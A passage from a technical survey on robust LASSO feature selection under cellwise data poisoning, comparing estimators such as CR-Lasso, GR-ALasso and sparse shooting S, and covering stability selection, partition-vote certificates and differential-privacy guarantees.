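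Subtracting the other features' contributions from the response can spread an error from one feature to the next. Take the row with feature values 1 and 2, a response of 3 and true coefficients (1, 1), and suppose the attacker changes the first value to 10. When the method fits the first feature, $3-2=1$ is left of the response, so the false 10 stands out. But when it fits the second, $3-10=-7$ is left, and the correct value of 2 looks false. The shooting S-estimator therefore corrects for the suspicious cell before it moves on. If it treats the 10 as a 1, $3-1=2$ is left for the second feature, which matches that feature's value.

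*Sparse regression for large data sets with outliers* (Bottmer, Croux and Wilms, 2022) extends the method to tables with more features than rows. This version, sparse shooting S, selects features by setting many coefficients to zero.

### An error term for every cell

The error-term method for false responses has a counterpart for false cells. Su, Tarr and colleagues (2023), in *CR-Lasso*, give each feature cell an error $\Delta_{ij}$ and each response an error $z_i$, and estimate them along with the coefficients:

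$$\min_{\beta,\Delta,z}\;\tfrac12\lVert y-(X-\Delta)\beta-z\rVert_2^2+\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}(x_{ij}-\Delta_{ij})^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|+\eta\sum_{i,j}|\Delta_{ij}|+\theta\sum_i|z_i| .$$

The features have centre 0 and spread 1, and the method measures the response residuals relative to the estimated noise. The second sum pulls corrected cells towards the centre, so the method mainly changes cells that are extreme and fit badly. The algorithm alternates between estimating the errors and running LASSO on the corrected table. It may stop at a local minimum.

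Su and colleagues set $\eta=2.58$ and $\theta=1$. Suppose there is one feature with a coefficient of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If a cell is 6 and the response is 0, the method moves the cell to 1.58. If the response is also 6, the cell is probably honest, yet the method still moves it to 3.58. This may partly explain why CR-Lasso did worse in their tests when honest features often took extreme values. More usefully for an attacker, the method never changes a cell between -1.58 and 1.58 in this example, however badly the cell fits. The response error then limits the damage, as Huber loss does.

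As a safeguard, CR-Lasso rejects any model in which it had to correct more than 30% of the cells of a selected feature. An attacker might therefore get a relevant feature excluded by putting conspicuous values in a third of its column. In a table of 200 rows and 50 features, this means changing 67 cells, or 0.7% of the total.

Su, Tarr and Muller (2021), in *Robust Variable Selection under Cellwise Contamination*, propose a different LASSO method, GR-ALasso, which avoids estimating cell errors. It replaces each value with a normal score that depends only on the value's rank in its column, so the largest of 100 values counts as 2.33, however large it is. It then computes correlations from these scores and uses them in an adaptive LASSO, which penalises a feature less if an initial estimate gives it a large coefficient. Su, Tarr and Muller prove that GR-ALasso selects the right features with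 probability tending to one, but only for clean, normally distributed data.

### How often the methods selected the right features

The GR-ALasso simulations used 100 rows and either 20 or 200 features, five of them relevant. False values filled 2%, 5% or 10% of the cells in each feature, in random positions, and each test ran 200 times. With 20 features and 2% false cells, even sparse LTS found all the relevant features. At 10%, GR-ALasso found about 95% of them, while robust LARS found only about 80% when the false values were largest.

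They also used Boston housing data, to which they added ten irrelevant features. The table shows how often each method selected the irrelevant features, and how often it selected the measure of nitrogen-oxide pollution, before and after 5% of the cells became false.

| Method | Irrelevant features selected, before | After | Pollution selected, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR-ALasso | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
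| LASSO | 1% | 1% | 0% | 70% |
| Sparse LTS | 2% | 11% | 0% | 30% |
| Robust LARS | 33% | 23% | 86% | 34% |
| Sparse shooting S | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nobody knows whether pollution belongs in the true model, but the false cells clearly affected whether LASSO selected it. Sparse shooting S looks perfectly stable because it selected the same single feature every time.

The CR-Lasso simulations had 200 rows, 50 or 300 features, ten relevant ones and up to 5% false cells in random positions. With 300 features and 5% false cells, only CR-Lasso's predictions stayed stable as the false values grew. The researchers give exact selection counts for a test on 100 genes from 84 women, in which DDC flagged about 3.6% of the cells. They treated the DDC-repaired table as the truth, generated responses from ten randomly chosen genes and trained each method on the unrepaired data. These are averages over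 200 runs:

| Method | Relevant genes found, of 10 | Irrelevant genes selected, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| CR-Lasso | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| Robust LARS | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| Sparse shooting S | 6.6 | 14.1 |
| Sparse LTS | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| LASSO | 9.3 | 22.2 |

Every method selected more irrelevant genes than relevant ones. LASSO found the most relevant genes, at the price of the longest list.

Christidis, Pyneeandee and Cohen Freue (2026) reach a different view of sparse shooting S in *Fast and Scalable Cellwise-Robust Ensembles for High-Dimensional Data*. Their tables had 50 rows and 500 highly correlated features, of which 50 to 200 were relevant, with 5% or 10% false cells. Of the seven methods, sparse shooting S had the smallest share of irrelevant features among its selections and ranked near the top for finding relevant ones, but its predictions were the worst. Their own method, FSCRE, predicted best.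 It repairs the features with DDC, builds ten small models that compete for features and share none, and averages their predictions.

### Random errors and chosen ones

Most of these tests involve no attacker. *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (2009), which set out the model of scattered false cells, mentions that their positions could depend on the honest data but assumes that they don't. The simulations of GR-ALasso and CR-Lasso make the same assumption.

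Christidis and colleagues ran a test on breast-cancer data that comes closer to an attack. The task was to predict the level of the oestrogen receptor, a protein, from the activity of 500 genes in 50 patients. They replaced 15% of the cells in the columns for the 30 most predictive genes with values ten standard deviations from the mean. This changes only 0.9% of all the cells, but if the positions are independent, about 99% of the rows contain at least one replaced cell.

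The elastic net's prediction errors hardly changed, with or without DDC, probably because it switched to correlated genes. However, it selected ESR1, the gene that encodes the protein, in 52% of runs before the contamination and only 38% after. Repairing the cells with DDC did not prevent this drop (the rate fell from 54% to 32%), probably because DDC fills in values predicted from other genes, which carry little information specific to ESR1. FSCRE's rate fell only from 90% to 84%. Some of its lead may come from having ten models, which gives each gene more chances of selection.

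The false values in this test were easy to spot. In their simulations, Christidis and colleagues also tried false cells that can look ordinary within their own columns. They set these cells along combinations of features that hardly vary in honest data, so the cells contradict the correlations between features, and DDC is designed to detect such contradictions. An attacker who wants to avoid detection would choose false values that fit the correlations.

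### False cells that fit the correlations

An attacker can evade DDC by changing correlated cells together. If three features have pairwise correlations of 0.9 and a row contains (-1, -1, -1), changing one value to 2 is conspicuous. Changing all three to 2 leaves a row that agrees with the correlations, so DDC should not flag it. This takes three times as many cells per row, so the attacker can alter only a third as many rows with the same budget. If the response no longer matches the features, a defence that examines residuals may still detect the change, unless the attacker changes the response as well.

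Using ranks does not protect against carefully placed false cells either. An attacker could change ten cells of an irrelevant feature in a table of 100 rows, putting the highest values in the five rows with the highest responses and the lowest values in the five rows with the lowest responses. The correlation GR-ALasso computes between this feature and the response would then rise from about 0 to about 0.41. Hubert and colleagues warn that related estimators, which also rely on pairwise correlations, are likely to perform worse when false cells are more adversarial.

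Uncorrelated features are even easier to falsify. Suppose features A and B are independent of each other and of all other features, both have the same distribution, and the response equals A plus noise. The attacker swaps the values of A and B in half of the rows. In a table of 1,000 rows and 100 features, this changes 1,000 cells, or 1%. The features still have the same joint distribution as before, so no rule based only on them can detect the swaps. Even with the response, no method can tell which of the two features belongs in the support, because the table would look the same if B were the relevant feature and the attacker had swapped the other half of the rows.

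## Stability, voting and certificates for selected features

A detector cannot find an attack that swaps two interchangeable features, but the attacker has to swap them in half of the rows. Some defences limit how much a small number of rows can change the selection, whatever those rows contain, so they do not need to recognise false rows. Several also provide a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated budget could change one particular output for one particular dataset.

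### Repeating the selection on random subsamples

LASSO's choice of features often depends on accidents of the sample. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, therefore run the selector on many random subsamples, each with about half of the rows, and keep the features that it selects most of the time. According to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), they suggest 100 subsamples and a threshold $\pi$ between 60% and 90%. If the selector picks $q$ of the $p$ features on average, the expected number of irrelevant features in the final list is at most

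$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p} .$$

With 1,000 features, $q=20$ and $\pi=0.9$, this is 0.5.

The bound covers errors that arise by chance. It assumes that the selector does better than random guessing and is equally likely to pick any irrelevant feature. An attacker who promotes one irrelevant feature violates the second assumption. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) introduces a variant that needs neither assumption, but its bound is still an average over random samples of unpoisoned data.

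Subsampling also gives each false row a lot of influence, because the row appears in half of the subsamples. Suppose one false row is enough to bring a decoy into LASSO's model, as the one-row theorem allows. With two such rows, about 75% of the subsamples contain at least one, so the decoy passes a threshold of 60%. With four, about 94% do, and the decoy passes a threshold of 90%.

Werner (2021), in *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness*, defines the breakdown point of stability selection as the smallest share of false rows that makes the final list likely to contain no relevant feature. He assumes the worst case, in which a subsample with enough false rows loses every relevant feature. If LASSO picks the strongest feature in all 100 clean subsamples and the threshold is 60%, an attacker has to spoil more than 40 subsamples to remove it. A single false row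 does this with a probability of about 97%.

Voting helps when the selector itself is robust. Werner considers 200 rows, 90 of them false, and 100 resamples of 100 rows each. An estimator that tolerates just under 50% false rows has an 82% chance of withstanding those in any one resample. At least one of the 100 fits is therefore practically certain to fail, and one failure is enough to ruin an average of the coefficients. With voting, the failures spoil only about 18 of the 100 votes.

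Werner proposes counting only the votes of the models that fit their subsamples best, and recommends this when contamination is low. But an attacker could exploit the rule by adding false rows without noise, as in the attack of Chen and colleagues on exhaustive search. Such rows improve the fit, so the rule might keep the poisoned models and drop the clean ones.

### Dividing the rows into parts that vote

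Using disjoint parts avoids the problem of overlapping subsamples, because each row then affects only one vote. Suppose an analyst divides the table into 51 parts, runs LASSO on each and keeps every feature selected in at least 26 of them. If a feature is selected in 40 parts, an attacker who changes 14 rows in place can alter at most 14 of those votes. At least 26 remain, so the feature stays selected whatever responses and feature values the attacker writes in those rows. This holds even if the attacker knows the division in advance and sees all the data.

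The same counting argument applies to unwanted additions. A feature with 11 votes can reach at most 25 after 14 changes, one short of the 26 needed for selection. To certify the whole list, the analyst finds the feature closest to the threshold. If the weakest selected feature has 40 votes and the strongest rejected one has 20, the list is safe against up to five changed rows, but a sixth could lift the rejected feature to 26.

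The analyst can compute all this on a table that may already be poisoned. If the attacker changed at most 14 rows, the clean table differs from the received one in at most 14 rows, so the vote on the clean table would have selected the same feature.

The argument depends on keeping the parts separate. An analyst who rescales the features or chooses $\lambda$ on the whole table lets one false row influence all 51 votes. If the assignment of rows to parts depends on their contents, a changed row may leave one part and enter another, which affects two votes, and the certificate then covers only seven changed rows. A row with one false cell counts as a changed row, so false cells scattered across different rows quickly reach the certificate's limit.

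These numbers are illustrative and do not come from a published certificate. However, Kifer, Smith and Thakurta (2012), in *Private Convex Empirical Risk Minimization and High-dimensional Regression*, select features by this kind of vote. They split $n$ rows into about $\sqrt n$ blocks, run LASSO on each and record the features with the $k$ largest coefficients. They then add random noise to the vote counts and return the $k$ features with the highest totals. They aimed to protect the privacy of the people in the data, and they state no guarantee against poisoning.

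### The cost of small parts

With $T$ parts, even a unanimous vote tolerates only $(T-1)/2$ changed rows. To certify a feature against 1% false rows, the analyst therefore needs parts of fewer than 50 rows, however large the table is. Against 5%, the parts must have fewer than 10 rows.

LASSO needs roughly $k\log p$ rows to find $k$ relevant features among $p$. For $k=5$ and $p=1{,}000$ this is about 35 rows, ignoring constant factors, so 51 parts need about 1,800 rows in total. Splitting the 59-row cancer-cell table of Alfons and colleagues this way would leave most parts with a single row. Kifer and colleagues require the number of rows to grow faster than $k^2\log^2p$, which is about 1,200 in the same example.

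Correlated features also split the vote. If two features are nearly identical, 26 parts may select one and 25 the other. The certificate for the winner then covers no changes, although every part found the same signal. With three such features, there may be no majority.

*Feature Selection from Differentially Private Correlations* (2024) avoids splitting the data into small parts. Instead, it ranks features by their correlation with the response, adding noise for privacy. This method outperformed that of Kifer and colleagues on several datasets with many features. Like robust matching pursuit, it can fail when features are correlated.

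### A certified list can be wrong

A certificate shows that a few false rows did not determine the output, but not that the output is correct. Suppose a relevant feature has a small coefficient, and only five of the 51 parts detect it, because of their size or by chance. The vote wrongly rejects the feature, and the certificate guarantees that it would still be rejected after any 20 changes.

More data in each part does not always help. In the earlier example in which every pair of features had a correlation of 0.4, ranking by products with the response placed every irrelevant feature above three of the ten relevant ones. If all 51 parts are large and vote by that ranking, those three features get no votes, and the certificate for leaving them out covers 25 changed rows. A certificate does not measure whether the selection is correct, and even a rule that ignored the data and always chose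 the first column would have an unlimited one.

Researchers don't know which features in real data are truly relevant, so they can't test a list of selected features for both accuracy and stability, as they can with predictions for test rows whose true responses they know.

### Certified predictions from a median

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, adapt partition and vote from classification to regression. They train one model on each of $T$ disjoint parts, with $T$ odd, and predict the median of the $T$ outputs. To certify that the prediction stays below an upper limit, they count the outputs $v$ at or below that limit. The prediction then withstands

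$$R = v-\left\lceil\frac T2\right\rceil$$

added or deleted rows. The lower limit works in the same way, and the smaller of the two numbers applies. For example, suppose the acceptable range is 90 to 110. If 45 of 51 models predict at most 110 and 40 predict at least 90, the certificate covers $\min(19,14)=14$ rows. The models can be of any type, and the proof assumes nothing about the distribution of the data.

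The same reasoning extends to coefficients, though Hammoudeh and Lowd do not apply it to them. If 40 of 51 LASSO fits give a feature a positive coefficient, changing any 14 rows in place leaves the median coefficient positive.

The formula assumes that changing one row can make a part's model give any output. This is usually too pessimistic, so Hammoudeh and Lowd also compute certificates that account for each model's own robustness. If 40 models lie on the right side of the limit and each needs at least two changes to cross it, an attacker who has to move 15 of them must make at least 30 changes. The certificate then covers 29 changes instead of 14. To establish that a model needs at least two deletions, they refit it without each of its rows in turn. This check covers only deletions, but it is still useful if the attacker only added rows, since deleting those rows restores the clean table.

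They tested the methods on five regression datasets and one spam dataset. A prediction counted as certified at a given level of corruption if it was guaranteed to stay close to the true response, within 15% for house prices and three years for life expectancy. On the Ames house price and life expectancy datasets, the best ensemble certified 50% of test predictions at 1% corruption, or about 26 of the roughly 2,600 training rows in each. This ensemble trained its models on overlapping data and used the refitting test, so the figure applies to deletions.

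A simpler method predicts the median response of the nearest training rows. Each added row can displace only one neighbour, so the vote works without dividing the data into parts. This method certified 30% of the Ames predictions at 4% corruption, but at low levels of corruption the ensembles certified up to 3.5 times as many predictions. Using small parts reduced accuracy here as well, even without an attack. The share of accurate predictions was up to 28% lower with the largest number of parts than with one model trained on all the data.

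*Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) divides the features, rather than the rows, among the models, so false values in one column reach only one model. This suits defence against attacks on a few sensors, and the models' votes can also yield certified regression. But all the models learn from the same response column, so an attacker who can change responses can affect every model.

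### Fewer parts with stronger guarantees

Recent work tries to avoid needing so many parts. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labels an attacker would have to change in each part to turn its vote to each possible class. It then finds the combination of turned votes that changes the overall result with the fewest label changes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, ten parts certified up to 26.5% more label changes than 1,000 parts did when one change was assumed to turn a vote. A single model trained on all the data could sometimes certify more than an ensemble.

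The result covers classification with corrupted labels and clean features, not joint corruption of both. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) has the same restriction. It computes exactly how many labels must change to alter one prediction, but only for small datasets. For larger ones, it splits the dataset into parts, solves the problem on each, and adds the answers to get a lower bound.

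Applying this idea to feature selection would require knowing how many rows in each part can be changed without changing the features LASSO selects. Privacy research provides a test for this.

### Differential privacy as a limit on every row

An algorithm is differentially private if adding or removing one person's data hardly changes the probability of any output. For two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one row, and any set of outputs $O$, the definition requires

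$$\Pr[A(D)\in O]\le e^{\tau}\Pr[A(D')\in O]+\delta ,$$

where $\tau$ is small and $\delta$ is tiny. The algorithm has to be random, which is why Kifer and colleagues add noise to their votes.

Applying the definition repeatedly limits the effect of several false rows. Suppose $\tau=0.1$, $\delta$ is negligible, and the algorithm selects the wrong features from the honest data 1% of the time. After an attacker adds ten rows, the probability of a wrong selection is at most $e^{1}\times1\%$, or about 2.7%. With 50 added rows, the factor is $e^5\approx148$, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. A replaced row counts as two changes. Deng and colleagues point out that this protection does not rely on secrecy, since it holds even if the attacker sees or chooses the entire training set.

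The guarantee needs a lot of data. Kifer and colleagues prove that if every one of $B$ blocks selects the right $k$ features, the noise spoils the result with probability at most $p\,e^{-\tau B/(4k)}$. For $p=1{,}000$, $k=5$ and $\tau=1$, this bound is 4.5% with 200 blocks, which take 40,000 rows because the number of blocks is $\sqrt n$. With $\tau=0.1$, as in the example with ten false rows, the same bound takes 2,000 blocks and four million rows.

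*Differentially Private Feature Selection via Stability Arguments* (Smith and Thakurta, 2013) gives methods that need fewer rows. The basic method measures how many rows someone would have to add or remove to reach a dataset on which the selection is unstable. It adds noise to this number and releases the selected features only if the result exceeds $\log(1/\delta)/\tau$; otherwise it gives no answer. With $\tau=1$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the cutoff is about 14 rows. An attacker who cannot get a false feature released may therefore still be able to block a correct list.

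Computing the distance exactly is usually impractical, so one version estimates it from random subsamples. It runs the selector on each subsample, finds the most common complete list of features, and uses that list's lead over the runner-up to bound the distance. Stability selection is similar, but its subsamples are far larger, and each row appears in half of them. With $\tau=1$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, each subsample in this version contains about 0.23% of the rows, or 226 out of 100,000. No row may appear in more than about 0.45% of the subsamples, so the result of a unanimous vote stays the same after about 110 rows are added or removed. This requires about five million runs of the selector.

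Research on private selection continues, for example with integer programming in *Differentially Private High-dimensional Variable Selection via Integer Programming* (2025).

### When LASSO needs no vote

Smith and Thakurta also prove that ordinary LASSO keeps the same support when someone adds or removes any $r$ rows, provided that there are enough data, the relevant features are not nearly collinear, the irrelevant features are only weakly related to them, and the nonzero coefficients are not too small. In both honest and false rows, every feature value must lie between -1 and 1 and every response between $-k$ and $k$. These bounds make the result consistent with the one-row theorem, and the conditions on the data make it consistent with the worst-case instability of sparse methods.

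The number of rows has to be at least of order

$$\max\left(k\log p,\;\frac{k^4r^2}{\log p},\;r\,k^{3/2}\right).$$

For $p=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, tolerating one false row requires about 1,400 rows, ignoring constant factors, and tolerating ten requires about 145,000. The tolerated share of false rows therefore shrinks as the table grows. A version with Huber loss replaces $k^4$ with $k^3\log n$, which helps only when the support size $k$ is larger than about $\log n$.

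The theorem describes data that an analyst can only hope to have, but Smith and Thakurta add a test for the table at hand. It checks four margins:

- how far the unused features are from entering the model
- how far the selected features are from being collinear
- how far the smallest nonzero coefficient is from zero
- how far the largest coefficient is from the cap of 1 that the method imposes

Each additional row the analyst wants to tolerate reduces every margin by a fixed amount. If all four margins are wide enough and the penalty is strong enough, adding or removing any $r$ rows within the caps cannot change the support. The test is quick to run and in effect certifies the list of features, even when an attacker changes responses and features together.

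Passing it takes a lot of data. In the paper's notation, the penalty in the averaged loss is $\Lambda/n$, and $\Lambda$ must exceed $16rk^2/\Psi$, where $\Psi$ measures how far the selected features are from being collinear. For $k=5$, $r=10$ and $\Psi=0.1$, $\Lambda$ must exceed 40,000. With 10,000 rows, the penalty would be above 4, which would set every coefficient to zero if the features are uncorrelated with a variance of 0.25. With a million rows, it would only need to exceed 0.04, and LASSO could still select features.

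### Attackers who cannot see the data

All of these guarantees hold even against an attacker who has read the whole table. Deng and colleagues proved that LASSO can be much safer against an attacker who knows only the distribution of the data, and a short calculation shows why. For each irrelevant feature $j$, let $\alpha_j$ be the sum of its products with LASSO's residuals over all rows. With the penalty scaled as in their paper, LASSO leaves the feature out as long as $|\alpha_j|$ is below $\lambda$. Each false row in their attack has a 1 in the target feature and in the response, so it raises $\alpha_j$ by 1. If $\alpha_j$ is negative, a response of -1 lowers it by 1 instead. So $\lambda-|\alpha_j|$ false rows, rounded up, are enough to get the feature selected.

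To see how large the gap can be, suppose $\lambda=50$ and there are 100,000 irrelevant features, whose $\alpha_j$ are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 10. The attacker may add ten rows.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| LASSO selects some irrelevant feature without an attack | about 6% |
| Ten rows add a feature that the attacker picks blindly | about 0.003% |
| At least one feature is within reach of ten rows | about 99.8% |

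An attacker who sees the data computes every $\alpha_j$, finds one above 40 or below -40, and almost always succeeds. An attacker who cannot see the data has to guess both the feature and the sign. If this attacker splits the ten rows between two features, each feature's $\alpha_j$ must already be beyond 45, and the combined chance of success falls to about 0.0007%. The attacker cannot push every feature at full strength at once, because the size of each false row is capped.

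Deng and colleagues can make the gap as wide as they like by adding irrelevant features, because this hardly changes the blind attacker's chance with any one of them. They also use the attack to argue that Smith and Thakurta's robustness theorem, which allows for an attacker who sees everything, cannot be improved much.

Secrecy of this kind is realistic when several parties train a model through a cryptographic protocol that shows each party only its own rows. But it protects the selection only if the weak point differs from sample to sample, as it does in the construction of Deng and colleagues. If an irrelevant feature is correlated with a relevant one, it may be close to selection in nearly every sample, and the attacker can then find it using substitute data. Substitute data was enough to disrupt LASSO's choices in the PDF test.
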